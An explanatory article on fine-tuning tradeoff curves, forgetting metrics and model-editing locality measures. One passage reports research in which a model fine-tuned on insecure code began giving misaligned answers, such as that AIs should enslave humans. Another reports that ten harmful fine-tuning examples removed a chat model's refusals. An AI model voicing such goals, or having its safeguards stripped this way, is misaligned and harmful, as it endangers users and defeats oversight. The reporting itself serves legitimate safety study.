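# Fine-tuning tradeoff curves: measuring task gains against side effects

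## What a fine-tuning tradeoff curve shows

Fine-tuning is the further training of a machine-learning model that has already gone through a first, much larger round of training. For example, a company might fine-tune a general language model on chemistry questions. This changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. Because the same weights produce all of its answers, a model that improves at chemistry may get worse at writing code. A fine-tuning tradeoff curve plots the gain on the target task, which is the task the training is for, against the off-target change, which is any change in the model's behaviour outside that task. Each point represents one model.

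### The training behind each point

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate a fixed set of example answers: training adjusts the weights so that each example answer becomes more probable. The quantity that training pushes down is the training loss. For a prompt x and an example answer y\*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, write it as

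L(θ) = − Σₜ log π_θ(y\*ₜ | x, y\*₍<ₜ₎)

where θ stands for the weights and π_θ for the probability that the model gives to the t-th token of the answer, given the prompt and the tokens before it. A token to which the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss. A token at 0.1 adds 2.3, so training pulls hardest on the tokens the model finds surprising.

Training proceeds in steps. Each step takes a batch of examples, works out the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and moves the weights in that direction. The learning rate sets how far they move. Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* gives the example that a rate of 0.3 adjusts the weights three times as strongly as a rate of 0.1. The learning rate, the batch size and the number of passes through the data (epochs) are hyperparameters, settings that someone picks before training starts. A configuration is one specific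 choice of these settings. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved during a run, so a single run can supply many points for a plot.

The training loss measures only how well the model fits the training data. Fine-tuning can also make a model lose abilities it had before, which is called forgetting. Joshi and colleagues tracked the training loss and how far the weights had moved during fine-tuning, hoping for an early warning of severe forgetting. Neither measure differed noticeably between the configurations that caused severe forgetting and those that did not. The off-target axis therefore needs separate tests.

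In on-policy training, the model learns from answers it writes itself during training, whereas in SFT it learns from answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, the best-known form of on-policy training, a reward then marks each answer as good or bad. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compares the losses for SFT and reinforcement learning, which look similar. SFT averages −log π(y|x) over the outside answers y. Reinforcement learning averages −A(x,y) log π(y|x) over answers sampled from the model, where A is the reward for an answer relative to the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. Training makes an answer with a positive A more probable and one with a negative A less probable.

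Full fine-tuning updates every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, introduced by Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) in *LoRA*, freezes each original weight matrix W₀, adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B and A, and trains only B and A. If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. At rank 16 (the rank is the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold about 131,000, or 0.8% as many. B starts at zero, so the model's behaviour is unchanged when training begins. Training then changes that behaviour, even though W₀ stays fixed, because the model computes with W₀ + BA. The added part acts on every prompt, including those unrelated to the target task.

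### Why one score per method misleads

If fine-tuning methods are ranked by how little they damage the model's other abilities, a method can rank well by barely training the model. At a learning rate of zero, for example, the model learns nothing and so forgets nothing. Biderman, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less*, call it trivial that models which change less also forget less, and treat the tradeoff between learning and forgetting as the real question.

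Real methods can also score well on forgetting because they learn little. Prashant, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates*, taught the model Qwen3-4B facts about invented authors and measured forgetting as the average change on four general benchmarks. Of the ten methods they tested, STM, which leaves the hardest tokens out of the loss, did best on the benchmarks, with an average change of +0.6 points, but worst on the target task, where accuracy rose only from 53.5% to 53.8%. Plain SFT reached 83.5% and lost an average of 9.6 points on the benchmarks. New names and facts are hard tokens almost by definition, so STM left out most of what the model needed to learn. Its low forgetting score was accurate, but it was not a good reason to choose the method. A method can also forget little while learning the task well. The paper's proposed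 schedule, which lowers the learning rate whenever the loss is high, reached 83.3% with an average benchmark change of +0.1 points.

Ranking methods by their best target score misleads in the opposite direction. Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to call software tools and compared two SFT configurations. One scored 1.03 percentage points higher on that task, but the other retained 9.27 points more on a suite of earlier abilities. Anyone who reported only the configuration with the higher task score would have concluded that SFT causes severe forgetting, when much of the loss came from the choice of learning rate and batch size.

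### Dominance and the Pareto frontier

With two numbers per model, some comparisons are easy and others require a judgement about what matters. A recipe is a training method together with its rule for setting hyperparameters and choosing a checkpoint. Suppose an invented recipe A has produced five checkpoints. Both columns are in percentage points relative to the original model, and off-target loss here means a drop in average benchmark accuracy, not the training loss.

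| Checkpoint | Target gain | Off-target loss |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 8 | 0.5 |
| P2 | 20 | 2 |
| P3 | 18 | 5 |
| P4 | 27 | 6 |
| P5 | 28 | 14 |

One model dominates another when it is at least as good on both axes and better on at least one. P2 dominates P3 because it gains more and loses less, so these two axes give no reason to pick P3 over P2. No other pair has a dominant model. For example, P4 gains 7 points more than P2 but also loses 4 points more, so choosing between them requires judging whether the extra gain is worth the extra loss.

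The models that no other tested model dominates form the Pareto frontier. For recipe A these are P1, P2, P4 and P5. The loss per point of gain rises steeply along the frontier. Moving from P1 to P2 adds 12 points of gain and 1.5 points of loss. Moving from P2 to P4 adds 7 points of gain and 4 of loss, and moving from P4 to P5 adds 1 point of gain and 8 of loss. That last rate is close to the one in the tool-calling experiment, where the last 1.03 points of accuracy came with a 9.27-point drop in retention. A team that looked only at the target task would choose P5.

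Such plots have a longer history in multi-task learning, where one model serves several tasks that compete for its capacity. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) define the frontier over all possible settings of the model's weights, and note that the best point on it for a practitioner depends on how much they value each task. Some methods build these priorities into training by minimising a weighted sum of the objectives, which is known as scalarization.

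An experiment includes only the models that someone trained, not all possible settings of the weights, so its frontier is provisional. A sixth checkpoint with a gain of 27 and a loss of 4 would dominate P4 and remove it from the frontier. The lines between the points may also mislead. The straight line from P2 to P4 passes through a gain of 23.5 and a loss of 4, but nobody has trained a model with those values, and perhaps no configuration of recipe A would produce one.

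### What counts as off-target change

The second axis can measure different things. In Recipe A, it measures lost ability, meaning questions or tasks that the original model got right and the tuned model gets wrong. An average score can hide these losses, because a model that loses ten answers in a hundred and gains ten others has the same average as a model in which nothing changed. Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, count the answers that flip from right to wrong separately from those that flip from wrong to right. Their tests show that off-target changes can also be improvements, since training models to follow instructions brought substantial gains in mathematics along with low to moderate forgetting. A wrong answer does not always mean that the model has lost the knowledge. They describe how a model specialised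 for code may respond to a question about a US president and then run on into program code, which makes the answer hard to extract.

A broader notion counts changed output of any kind, whether or not an answer becomes wrong. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the distance of one probability distribution Q from another, P:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) ln( P(x) / Q(x) )

The sum runs over all possible outputs x. With the natural logarithm, the unit is the nat. Say the original model answers a yes-or-no question with probabilities (0.5, 0.5) and the tuned model with (0.6, 0.4). Then

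KL = 0.5 ln(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ −0.091 + 0.112 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The KL divergence between identical distributions is zero. When the distributions differ, their order matters. For (0.5, 0.5) and (0.99, 0.01), the divergence is about 1.61 nats with (0.5, 0.5) first and 0.64 nats with (0.99, 0.01) first, so a KL value means little unless the reader knows which model came first.

*SAFE-DRIFT* (Jung, Pandia and colleagues, 2026) defines off-target drift this way, averaging the KL divergence over a set of reference prompts with the original model first. A reworded but equally correct answer increases this figure, so it is a poor measure of damage. But it provides a guarantee that accuracy scores don't. If the average divergence is D, the probability of any chosen set of bad outputs on those prompts rises by at most √(D/2) on average. In the yes-or-no case, the formula allows a rise of 0.10,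 and the probability of "yes" rose by that much. The guarantee is weak for rare behaviour, because guaranteeing a rise of at most one percentage point requires a divergence of no more than 0.0002 nats. It doesn't cover prompts outside the reference set.

Some papers measure KL divergence on the target task's own prompts. Shenfeld and colleagues do this because they found it predicts forgetting on other tasks. That makes it a possible cause or warning sign of forgetting, so it does not belong on the off-target axis.

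Fine-tuning can also introduce unwanted behaviour that the original model did not show. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks whose answers contained security flaws. The tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as intended. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, it also gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, including the claim that AIs should enslave humans. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those questions. Models tuned on this data still refused most openly harmful requests, so they would probably have passed a test of refusals alone. The researchers found the misaligned behaviour by looking for it with open-ended questions.

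A model can therefore change little on one off-target measure and a lot on another. It may keep all its benchmark scores while a fifth of its answers to certain questions turn hostile, or it may word every answer differently without losing any ability. Two tradeoff curves that plot different off-target quantities are not comparable, even if both axes are labeled "forgetting".

### One run, one sweep, or all runs

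Curves that look alike can also differ in what connects their points. The simplest kind follows one training run over time. Betley and colleagues saved checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct every ten steps and measured both coding task performance and misalignment at each. Such a curve can help in deciding when to stop that run, but it doesn't show what would happen at other learning rates. Stopping early may not help either. In Joshi and colleagues' runs, severe forgetting began early in training, so fewer epochs would not have prevented it.

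A sweep is a set of runs that differ only in chosen hyperparameters. Joshi and colleagues train for two epochs and vary the learning rate, so the models along their curve differ in how aggressively they were trained. Biderman and colleagues sweep over training length, and each dot on their curves is a model trained separately for its own duration. Training each model separately matters because learning rates usually fall towards the end of a run, and a checkpoint saved halfway through a long run has not had that final phase.

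If P1 to P5 were successive checkpoints of one run, the step from P2 to P3 would mean that further training made the model worse on both axes for a while. If they were the final models from five runs with different learning rates, it would mean only that one learning rate was a bad choice.

The frontier over all runs pools every model and discards any that another model dominates. Shenfeld and colleagues trained dozens of models per method under different hyperparameters and drew the frontier through the best. Liu, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Optimizer-Model Consistency*, pooled every run of a learning-rate search together with its intermediate checkpoints. Neighbouring points may come from unrelated configurations, so moving along the frontier does not correspond to changing any single setting. The frontier estimates the best a method can do when tuned for both axes, which can differ from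 what it does at its usual settings. When Liu and colleagues kept only the learning rate that was best for the target task, they reproduced the earlier finding that LoRA forgets less than full fine-tuning. On the pooled frontier, however, every LoRA checkpoint was beaten by a full fine-tuning checkpoint.

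## Measuring what was learned and what was forgotten

The standard measures of learning and forgetting come from continual learning, the study of models that train on several tasks in sequence. Fine-tuning is a two-stage case, with the model's original training first and the target task second. The measures are easier to follow with three tasks.

### The accuracy matrix

In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) test a model on every task each time it finishes training on one. The scores form a matrix R, where R(i, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task i. In this invented example, the scores are percentages, and a dash marks a task the model has not yet been trained on.

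| After training on | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 80 | – | – |
| Task 2 | 70 | 85 | – |
| Task 3 | 60 | 75 | 90 |

Average accuracy is the mean of the last row. With T tasks,

ACC = (1/T) Σᵢ R(T, i) = (60 + 75 + 90) / 3 = 75

Backward transfer compares the last row with the diagonal, which holds the score on each task just after the model trained on it. The sum leaves out the last task, because no training came after it:

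BWT = (1/(T−1)) Σᵢ [R(T, i) − R(i, i)] = [(60 − 80) + (75 − 85)] / 2 = −15

A negative value means that later training damaged earlier tasks, and a positive value means that it improved them.

Now take a second model that scores 60 on each of the three tasks, both right after learning it and at the end. Its backward transfer of zero suggests perfect retention but doesn't show that it learned each task 20 to 30 points less well than the first model did. Its average accuracy is only 60. On task 1, the two models finish with the same score, even though the first one lost 20 points.

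Something close to this happened in Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's experiments, whose tasks were 20 sets of handwritten digits, each rotated by a different angle. One baseline used a separate small network for each task. Later training could not change the earlier networks, so backward transfer was zero by design, and average accuracy was 56%. A second baseline, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), penalises changes to the weights that mattered most for earlier tasks. It reached almost the same average, 55%, but with a backward transfer of −19 points. Adding the lost points back gives EWC an average accuracy of about 73% on tasks it had just learned.

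A model can therefore reach the same final average accuracy by learning little and keeping it, or by learning more and losing some. When average accuracies are similar, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato prefer the model with higher backward transfer. A team that fine-tunes for the newest task might reasonably prefer the model that learned more, even if it also forgot more.

A method that learns less does not necessarily forget less. In *Forgetting in Language Models*, Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a small language model on mathematical text, using the same low learning rate for every method. LoRA learned less than full fine-tuning but forgot more of the original training text.

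### Forgetting and intransigence

Backward transfer ignores everything that happens between the first score on a task and the last. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, measure forgetting from the best score the model ever had. If a(l, j) is the accuracy on task j after training on task l, forgetting of task j after task k is

f(j, k) = max₍l<k₎ a(l, j) − a(k, j)

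They give the example of a first task with accuracies of 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 over four stages of training. Forgetting is measured from the best score, so it is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. Backward transfer is measured from the first score, 0.7, so it shows a loss of only 0.2. In the matrix above, each task's first score was also its best, so both measures give an average loss of 15 points.

For a fine-tuning run with saved checkpoints, the baseline for measuring forgetting depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to replace the original model needs the drop in score from that model. The drop from the run's highest score shows whether an earlier checkpoint was better, though the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the true peak.

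Chaudhry and colleagues pair forgetting with intransigence, the inability to learn a new task:

I(k) = a\*(k) − a(k, k)

Here a\*(k) is the accuracy on task k of a reference model trained simultaneously on the data from all the tasks so far. If the reference model scores 92 on task 3 in the invented example, the first model has an intransigence of 2 points and the flat model has an intransigence of 32. Either measure can be negative, which is good. Negative forgetting means the model improved on an old task, and negative intransigence means it learned the new task better than the reference model did.

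Their results on handwritten digits show how much the two measures can differ. The model learned the ten digits two at a time, and at test time it had to choose among all the digits it had seen so far.

| Method | Average accuracy | Forgetting | Intransigence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 38.0% | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| EWC | 55.8% | 0.08 | 0.77 |
| EWC with stored examples | 79.7% | 0.14 | 0.22 |

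EWC alone forgot the least, but it was 77 points worse than the reference model on the last pair of digits. Adding training on ten stored examples of each earlier digit closed most of that gap. This raised forgetting from 0.08 to 0.14 but also raised average accuracy by 24 points, so ranking the two methods by forgetting alone would put the less accurate one first.

### From earlier tasks to a suite of benchmarks

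A language model's original training has no single test score to put in the matrix, so researchers use a suite of benchmarks in place of the earlier tasks. The matrix then has only two rows, one for the original model and one for the tuned model, and backward transfer is the average change across the suite. Marek and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting by average accuracy on three science and general-knowledge benchmarks. For models they had trained from scratch, they used the loss on the kind of text the models were originally trained on. That loss covers far more than any suite, but it doesn't show which abilities declined.

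Intransigence is harder to apply to fine-tuning, because it requires a reference model trained on the original and new data together. Chaudhry and colleagues allow an approximation when training the reference takes too much compute. *InstructReplay* (Shi, Kou and Zhou, 2026) instead reports acquisition, the rise in the share of target questions that the model answers correctly. Acquisition is simpler to measure, but a gain of 15 points could be nearly all that the model could have learned or only a small part of it.

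An average over a suite depends heavily on which benchmarks it includes and how they are scored. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned three models on short factual answers in two subject areas and tested them on five benchmarks. Accuracy fell by an average of 35 points on the four that require a written answer, but by only 0.4 points on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They scored MMLU by checking which option the model gave the highest probability, so the model did not have to write anything. The average decline across all five benchmarks was 28 points. If four of the five had shown the same drop as MMLU, the average decline would have been about 7 points.

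Much of the damage was to the form of the answers. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, and the tuned models became terse everywhere. On a test of instruction-following, the typical response shrank from 190 words to 20. Asked for a letter to a friend in all lowercase, one model wrote a single sentence that began with a capital. On a set of reasoning problems, the scoring program could not extract an answer from 45% of responses, up from 6% before tuning.

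Gains on some benchmarks can also cancel losses on others. Cho, Chunara and Behrouz (2026), in *Self-Preservation in Language Models*, trained Qwen3-1.7B to detect the stance of a text and measured the change on four other tasks. At one learning rate the mean change was −3.03 points, which sounds mild, but the worst task fell by 19.63. The other three must therefore have gained about 2.5 points each on average. Shi and colleagues guard against this by counting any gain as zero before averaging,

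F = (1/n) Σₖ max(0, G⁰ₖ − Gₖ)

where G⁰ₖ and Gₖ are the scores on benchmark k before and after fine-tuning and n is the number of benchmarks. A 10-point gain and a 10-point loss then give a forgetting score of 5 instead of 0. They also report the largest single decline.

Gains and losses also cancel out within a single benchmark, which is why Harmon and colleagues count individual answers that flip. In a light fine-tuning run by Cho and colleagues, 3.56% of answers went from right to wrong and 3.61% from wrong to right, so accuracy rose by 0.05 points. They recommend reporting retention, the percentage of initially correct answers that stay correct. In the stance-detection run with the mean change of −3.03 points, retention was only 82%.

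Counting flips brings in a new error, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Two models that guess at random on a two-option test will appear to show 25% forgetting, although neither knew anything. Harmon and colleagues estimate the flips due to chance and subtract them. With k options and accuracies a₀ before and a₁ after,

F_chance = [(1 − a₀)/(k − 1)] × (1 − a₁)

The first factor estimates the share of questions that the original model got right by luck, and the second is the share that the tuned model gets wrong. Suppose accuracy on a four-option test is 60% both before and after tuning, and 12% of answers flip from right to wrong. Chance accounts for (0.4/3) × 0.4, or about 5.3%, which leaves about 6.7% as the estimate of forgetting. The formula assumes that the two models guess independently. A lightly tuned model will probably repeat many of the original model's guesses, in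 which case the correction subtracts too much.

### Suppressed and lost abilities

A lower benchmark score means that the model gives fewer right answers to those questions with that prompt and scoring method, but the model may have only stopped using the ability rather than lost it. Harmon and colleagues found that code-specialised models appeared to forget a lot when tested with a chat-style prompt, but much less when the prompt included a few worked examples.

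Retraining gives a stronger test of whether a model has forgotten something. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, taught a model facts about 100,000 invented people, then trained it to answer questions about them, and then taught it facts about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of the last stage, accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10%. The researchers then briefly retrained the model on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. Accuracy recovered to 96%, even when they retrained the model from the end of the last stage. The retraining data contained nothing about the people in the test, so the facts must still have been in the weights.

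Sometimes a model recovers old facts without retraining on old material. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found that recall of old facts could collapse early in fine-tuning, partly return as the model learned the new facts, and then decline slowly. They think early updates push the internal representations of all the old facts in one shared direction, towards the kind of answer the new data contains, so that the model can no longer recall the old facts even though their representations remain distinct from one another. To test this on a pretrained model, OLMo 2 1B, they removed the strongest direction from the update to each weight matrix. The model then recalled most of the old facts again, though recall of the new ones fell somewhat. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. A checkpoint from the middle of such a run would look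 worse than a later one, so a single accuracy measurement can't distinguish the temporary collapse from the slow decline.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, measured the two kinds of forgetting separately. They trained small transformers on an artificial grammar in which every symbol can expand into six pairs of lower-level symbols. The six pairs are synonyms, and four rounds of expansion produce a sequence of 16 tokens. The researchers then deleted half of the rules and fine-tuned the models only on sequences that used the other half. The deleted rules no longer appeared in the training data, but nothing in the data contradicted them.

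To measure behaviour, the researchers let the model write sequences and counted how often it used a deleted rule. The rate fell quickly from one half to nearly zero in all four repetitions of the experiment, each with its own grammar. To measure internal representation, they replaced part of an allowed sequence with a deleted synonym and compared the model's internal activity on the two versions. The similarity is close to 1 if the model still treats them as equivalent. It stayed close to 1 after the model had stopped using the deleted rules in its writing, and began to fall only after orders of magnitude more training steps. Until then, the model could also still use deleted rules in its input to predict what came next.

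Suppression and the loss of representation also respond differently to the learning rate η. Each training step moves the weights by roughly η, so t steps in the same direction cover a distance of about ηt, while t steps in random directions cover only about η√t. The number of steps needed to cover a given distance is therefore proportional to 1/η when the steps align and 1/η² when they are random. Over a tenfold range of learning rates, the time to suppression scaled as 1/η and the time to loss of representation as 1/η². This suggests that the training signal suppresses the behaviour, and that accumulated noise in the updates later degrades the representation. At a tenth of the learning rate, suppression takes ten times as many steps and the loss of representation a hundred times as many, so the ability stays unused but intact for longer.

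The evidence is weaker for more realistic models. Luo and colleagues also trained a model with 34 million parameters on mixed English and French text, then fine-tuned it on English alone. French nearly vanished from its output before step 100, and the representation of French deteriorated only after that. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, the model could relearn French almost at once, but after 1,000 or more it needed nearly as much training as a model that had never seen French. With Qwen2.5-Coder, a code model in practical use, they saw a similar separation only "in limited cases". Their main experiments cover only fine-tuning on a narrower version of the original data, and fine-tuning on a new task may have different effects.

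Whether an ability is suppressed or erased matters more for some uses of a model than for others. A model that has stopped writing French is no use to someone who wants French text, even if the ability remains in its weights, so suppressed abilities belong on the off-target axis. But they may take much less training to restore than erased ones. Zheng and colleagues trained a Llama 2 chat model on ten examples, after which it complied with every harmful request in a standard test. Training it on ten examples of refusals then restored its safety score to about 99%. Easy restoration is a problem for anyone who fine-tunes a model to remove a dangerous ability, since a score of zero may mean only that the ability is suppressed.

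Fast recovery on questions that were not in the retraining data is good evidence that an ability survived. Slow recovery is harder to interpret. In the artificial grammar, relearning the deleted rules began to take longer while their representations were still intact. This happened because continued fine-tuning kept making those rules less probable, and retraining had to undo that first.

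## Measuring whether unrelated behaviour stayed the same

Accuracy scores measure whether a model still gives right answers. Someone who corrects a single fact in a model usually also wants everything else about the model to stay the same, so model-editing researchers have developed measures that compare the tuned model with the original instead of with an answer key.

### Model editing and its two aims

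Model editing changes a model's output for one stored fact. *Fast Model Editing at Scale* (Mitchell, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a model trained in 2019 that still names Theresa May as the UK's prime minister. The edit supplies one question and a new answer, Boris Johnson. The edited model should give the new answer to that question and to rephrasings of it, which is efficacy in a broad sense. It should also show locality, or specificity, meaning that its output for unrelated questions, such as which team Messi plays for, does not change.

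Some methods fine-tune the model on the one example, and others calculate a change to a few weights directly. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME, which treats one weight matrix as a table of keys and values. The key is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as the Space Needle, and the value leads to an attribute, such as Seattle. To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME finds a value that produces the answer "Paris", then calculates the change to the matrix that links the key to this value while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible. MEMIT, a later method from the same group, spreads the change over several layers and can make thousands of edits at once.

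The method of Mitchell and colleagues, MEND, trains small networks to turn an ordinary fine-tuning update into a more targeted one. Their training objective adds the two aims together:

L = 0.1 × L_edit + KL( p_original(· | x_loc) ‖ p_edited(· | x_loc) )

L_edit is the loss on the new answer, and x_loc is a randomly chosen input that is very likely unrelated to the edit. This is scalarization, with the weight on the edit fixed at 0.1.

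In their tests, however, Mitchell and colleagues measured locality by "drawdown", the loss of performance on other data. For text generation, they used the rise in perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss per token. Plain fine-tuning of the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo achieved 55% edit success and raised perplexity by 0.195. Adding a KL penalty reduced the rise to 0.026 but lowered edit success to 40%. MEND achieved 81% edit success with a rise of 0.057, so it edited more successfully than penalised fine-tuning but increased perplexity more.

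### Scoring two candidate answers

Randomly chosen questions are rarely similar enough to an edited fact to show damage. Meng and colleagues tested seven editing methods on GPT-2 XL using zsRE, a set of factual questions. Accuracy on unrelated facts was 24.2% before editing and between 23.2% and 24.9% afterwards, depending on the method. They concluded that this score was not a sensitive measure of damage, since an edit is most likely to cause unintended changes to facts about similar subjects.

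They built CounterFact to test those subjects. It contains 21,919 false statements to insert, each with prompts about neighbours, which are other subjects that share the original answer. If the edit changes the actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue from French to English, the neighbours are other native speakers of French, such as Montesquieu. For each neighbour prompt, let P\*(o) be the edited model's probability for the original answer, French, and P\*(o′) its probability for the inserted answer, English. Then

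neighbourhood score = share of prompts with P\*(o) > P\*(o′)

neighbourhood magnitude = average of P\*(o) − P\*(o′)

Plain fine-tuning, which had cost one point on zsRE, lowered the neighbourhood score of GPT-2 XL from 78.1% to 40.4%.

Both measures ignore every answer except those two. Suppose a model completes "The native language of Montesquieu is" with these invented probabilities:

| Next word | Before the edit | After the edit |
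|---|---|---|
| French | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| English | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Latin | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Italian | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| German | 0.05 | 0.46 |

French is still more probable than English, so the prompt counts as a success, and the magnitude is 0.30 both before and after. But the most probable answer is now German. The KL divergence from the original model, by contrast, is

0.30 ln(0.30/0.02) + 0.15 ln(0.15/0.02) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.46) ≈ 1.00 nats

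French and English contribute nothing to this sum, because their probabilities did not move.

*Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (Hoelscher-Obermaier, Persson and colleagues, 2023) proposed this measure for neighbour prompts and called it neighbourhood KL divergence. After the researchers used ROME to edit GPT-2-medium so that the Louvre was in Rome, mentioning the Louvre was enough to make the model complete "Obama was born in" with "Rome". The paper's benchmark, CounterFact+, therefore makes each neighbour prompt harder by putting the edited statement in front of it. For example, the statement that Darrieux's mother tongue is English comes before the question about Montesquieu. The table gives neighbourhood scores for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. FT-L fine-tunes a single layer and limits how far each weight may move.

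| Model | CounterFact | CounterFact+ |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| FT-L | 0.79 | 0.54 |
| ROME | 0.79 | 0.33 |
| MEMIT | 0.82 | 0.40 |

The unedited model also drops by 0.20 on the harder prompts, so the prompts cause part of the decline. Relative to the unedited model, the damage from MEMIT grows from 0.01 on the original prompts to 0.23 on the harder ones, while the damage from FT-L grows only from 0.04 to 0.09. MEMIT is the best of the three methods on the original prompts, and FT-L is the best on the harder ones. This doesn't make FT-L the better editor, because in tests by Meng and colleagues, constrained fine-tuning of GPT-J carried the new fact over to only 48% of rephrased prompts, compared with 99% for ROME.

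The KL results for GPT-J show the same reversal, but their scale is unclear. On CounterFact+, Hoelscher-Obermaier and colleagues report a KL divergence of 0.000018 for ROME, while the average magnitude moves from 0.11 to −0.12. Changing the difference between two probabilities by 0.23 requires a shift of at least 0.115 in total probability. By the √(D/2) bound given earlier, the KL divergence must then be at least 0.026 nats, over a thousand times larger than the published figures. Those figures may be averages over the vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens instead of sums. If so, they can still be used to rank the methods against one another, but they aren't comparable with KL values from other papers.

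### Three faults in fixed-answer scoring

Many locality tests still compare the edited model's output with an answer from the dataset. In *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) find three faults in this practice.

The dataset accepts one string as the correct answer. The model may have given a different answer before the edit, or it may give the right answer in other words, such as "MIT" for "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Either way, the test counts an error that the edit did not cause.

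Scores can also reflect fluency instead of knowledge. After "Massachusetts", the words "Institute of Technology" are probable whatever the question was. Token accuracy is the share of answer tokens that the model ranks first. Predictable words like these inflate it because the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens before each prediction, a procedure called teacher forcing. *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) found that teacher forcing also exaggerates how often edits succeed, especially for the weaker methods.

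Finally, right-or-wrong marking reduces a continuous shift in the model's behaviour to a yes or no. Exact matching counts a harmless rewording as a failure, while a test that only compares the original answer with the inserted one misses any change that doesn't make the model prefer the inserted answer.

To see how common these problems are, Liu and colleagues asked an unedited Llama-3-8B-Instruct 2,000 locality questions from ZsRE. A second language model judged that only about 33% of the responses agreed with the dataset's answers. Even on those questions, the exact-match score was 0.5%, so exact match rejected almost every answer that was right in substance. Token accuracy was 40.6% on the questions where the model agreed with the dataset and 37.6% where it did not. Because token accuracy differs by only three points between known and unknown facts, it can hardly measure whether an edit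 preserved knowledge.

On MCF, a version of CounterFact, the model agreed with the dataset on 51% of questions. It passed the two-candidate comparison on 97.6% of the questions where it agreed, but also on 81.2% of those where it didn't.

They propose comparing the two models directly, without an answer key. One measure is the KL divergence between their next-token probabilities at the end of the question, with the original model's distribution as the first argument. The other is top-k overlap, the share of the original model's k most probable tokens that are also among the edited model's top k. In the Montesquieu example, top-1 overlap is zero because the most probable token changes from French to German. Top-2 overlap is 50% because French is the only token in both models' top two. Both measures use only the first token of the answer, so they can miss changes that appear later in a response.

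### Tracking the locality penalty

Liu and colleagues then tested whether the scores respond when an edit disturbs the model more. MEMIT chooses its change Δ to a weight matrix W by minimising

Σᵢ ‖(W + Δ)kᵢ − mᵢ‖² + λ Σⱼ ‖Δkⱼ‖²

The first sum makes the keys kᵢ of the edited facts produce the desired values mᵢ. The second penalises any effect on the keys kⱼ of other facts, so a smaller λ allows larger effects on them. The researchers made 2,000 MCF edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct in one batch at each of five values of λ, including the usual 15,000.

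| λ | Exact match | Two-candidate score | KL | Top-1 overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 21.3% | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 22.2% | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 23.8% | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 | 23.4% | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 23.1% | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 23.0% | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, with 1 for perfect agreement. Its absolute value between each metric and the size of the disturbance is 1.00 for KL and top-1 overlap, 0.87 for the two-candidate score and 0.20 for exact match. The two-candidate score thus ranks the models almost correctly, so Liu and colleagues overstate their case when they describe the old metrics, as a group, as weakly correlated. But the score varies by only 2.6 points here, compared with 25.9 for top-1 overlap, so ordinary noise could easily hide a real difference.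 With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same score varied by 17.3 points and ranked the models perfectly.

On ZsRE, the fixed-answer scores improved even as the model's outputs changed more. As λ fell from its highest to its lowest value, KL rose from 0.046 to 1.032 and top-1 overlap fell from 82.6% to 29.4%, but token accuracy rose from 39.4% to 42.9% and exact match from 0.6% to 4.8%. The reported τ values of 0.60 and 0.73 don't show this because they omit the sign. The scores may have risen because 2,000 edits with short answers taught the model to answer in the dataset's style.

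The comparison also favours the new measures because the penalty limits how far the model's internal activity moves, so a measure of change should track it better than a measure of correctness. Tracking the penalty closely shows that KL and top-k overlap are sensitive, but not that the changes they detect are harmful. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty's strength does not fully determine locality.

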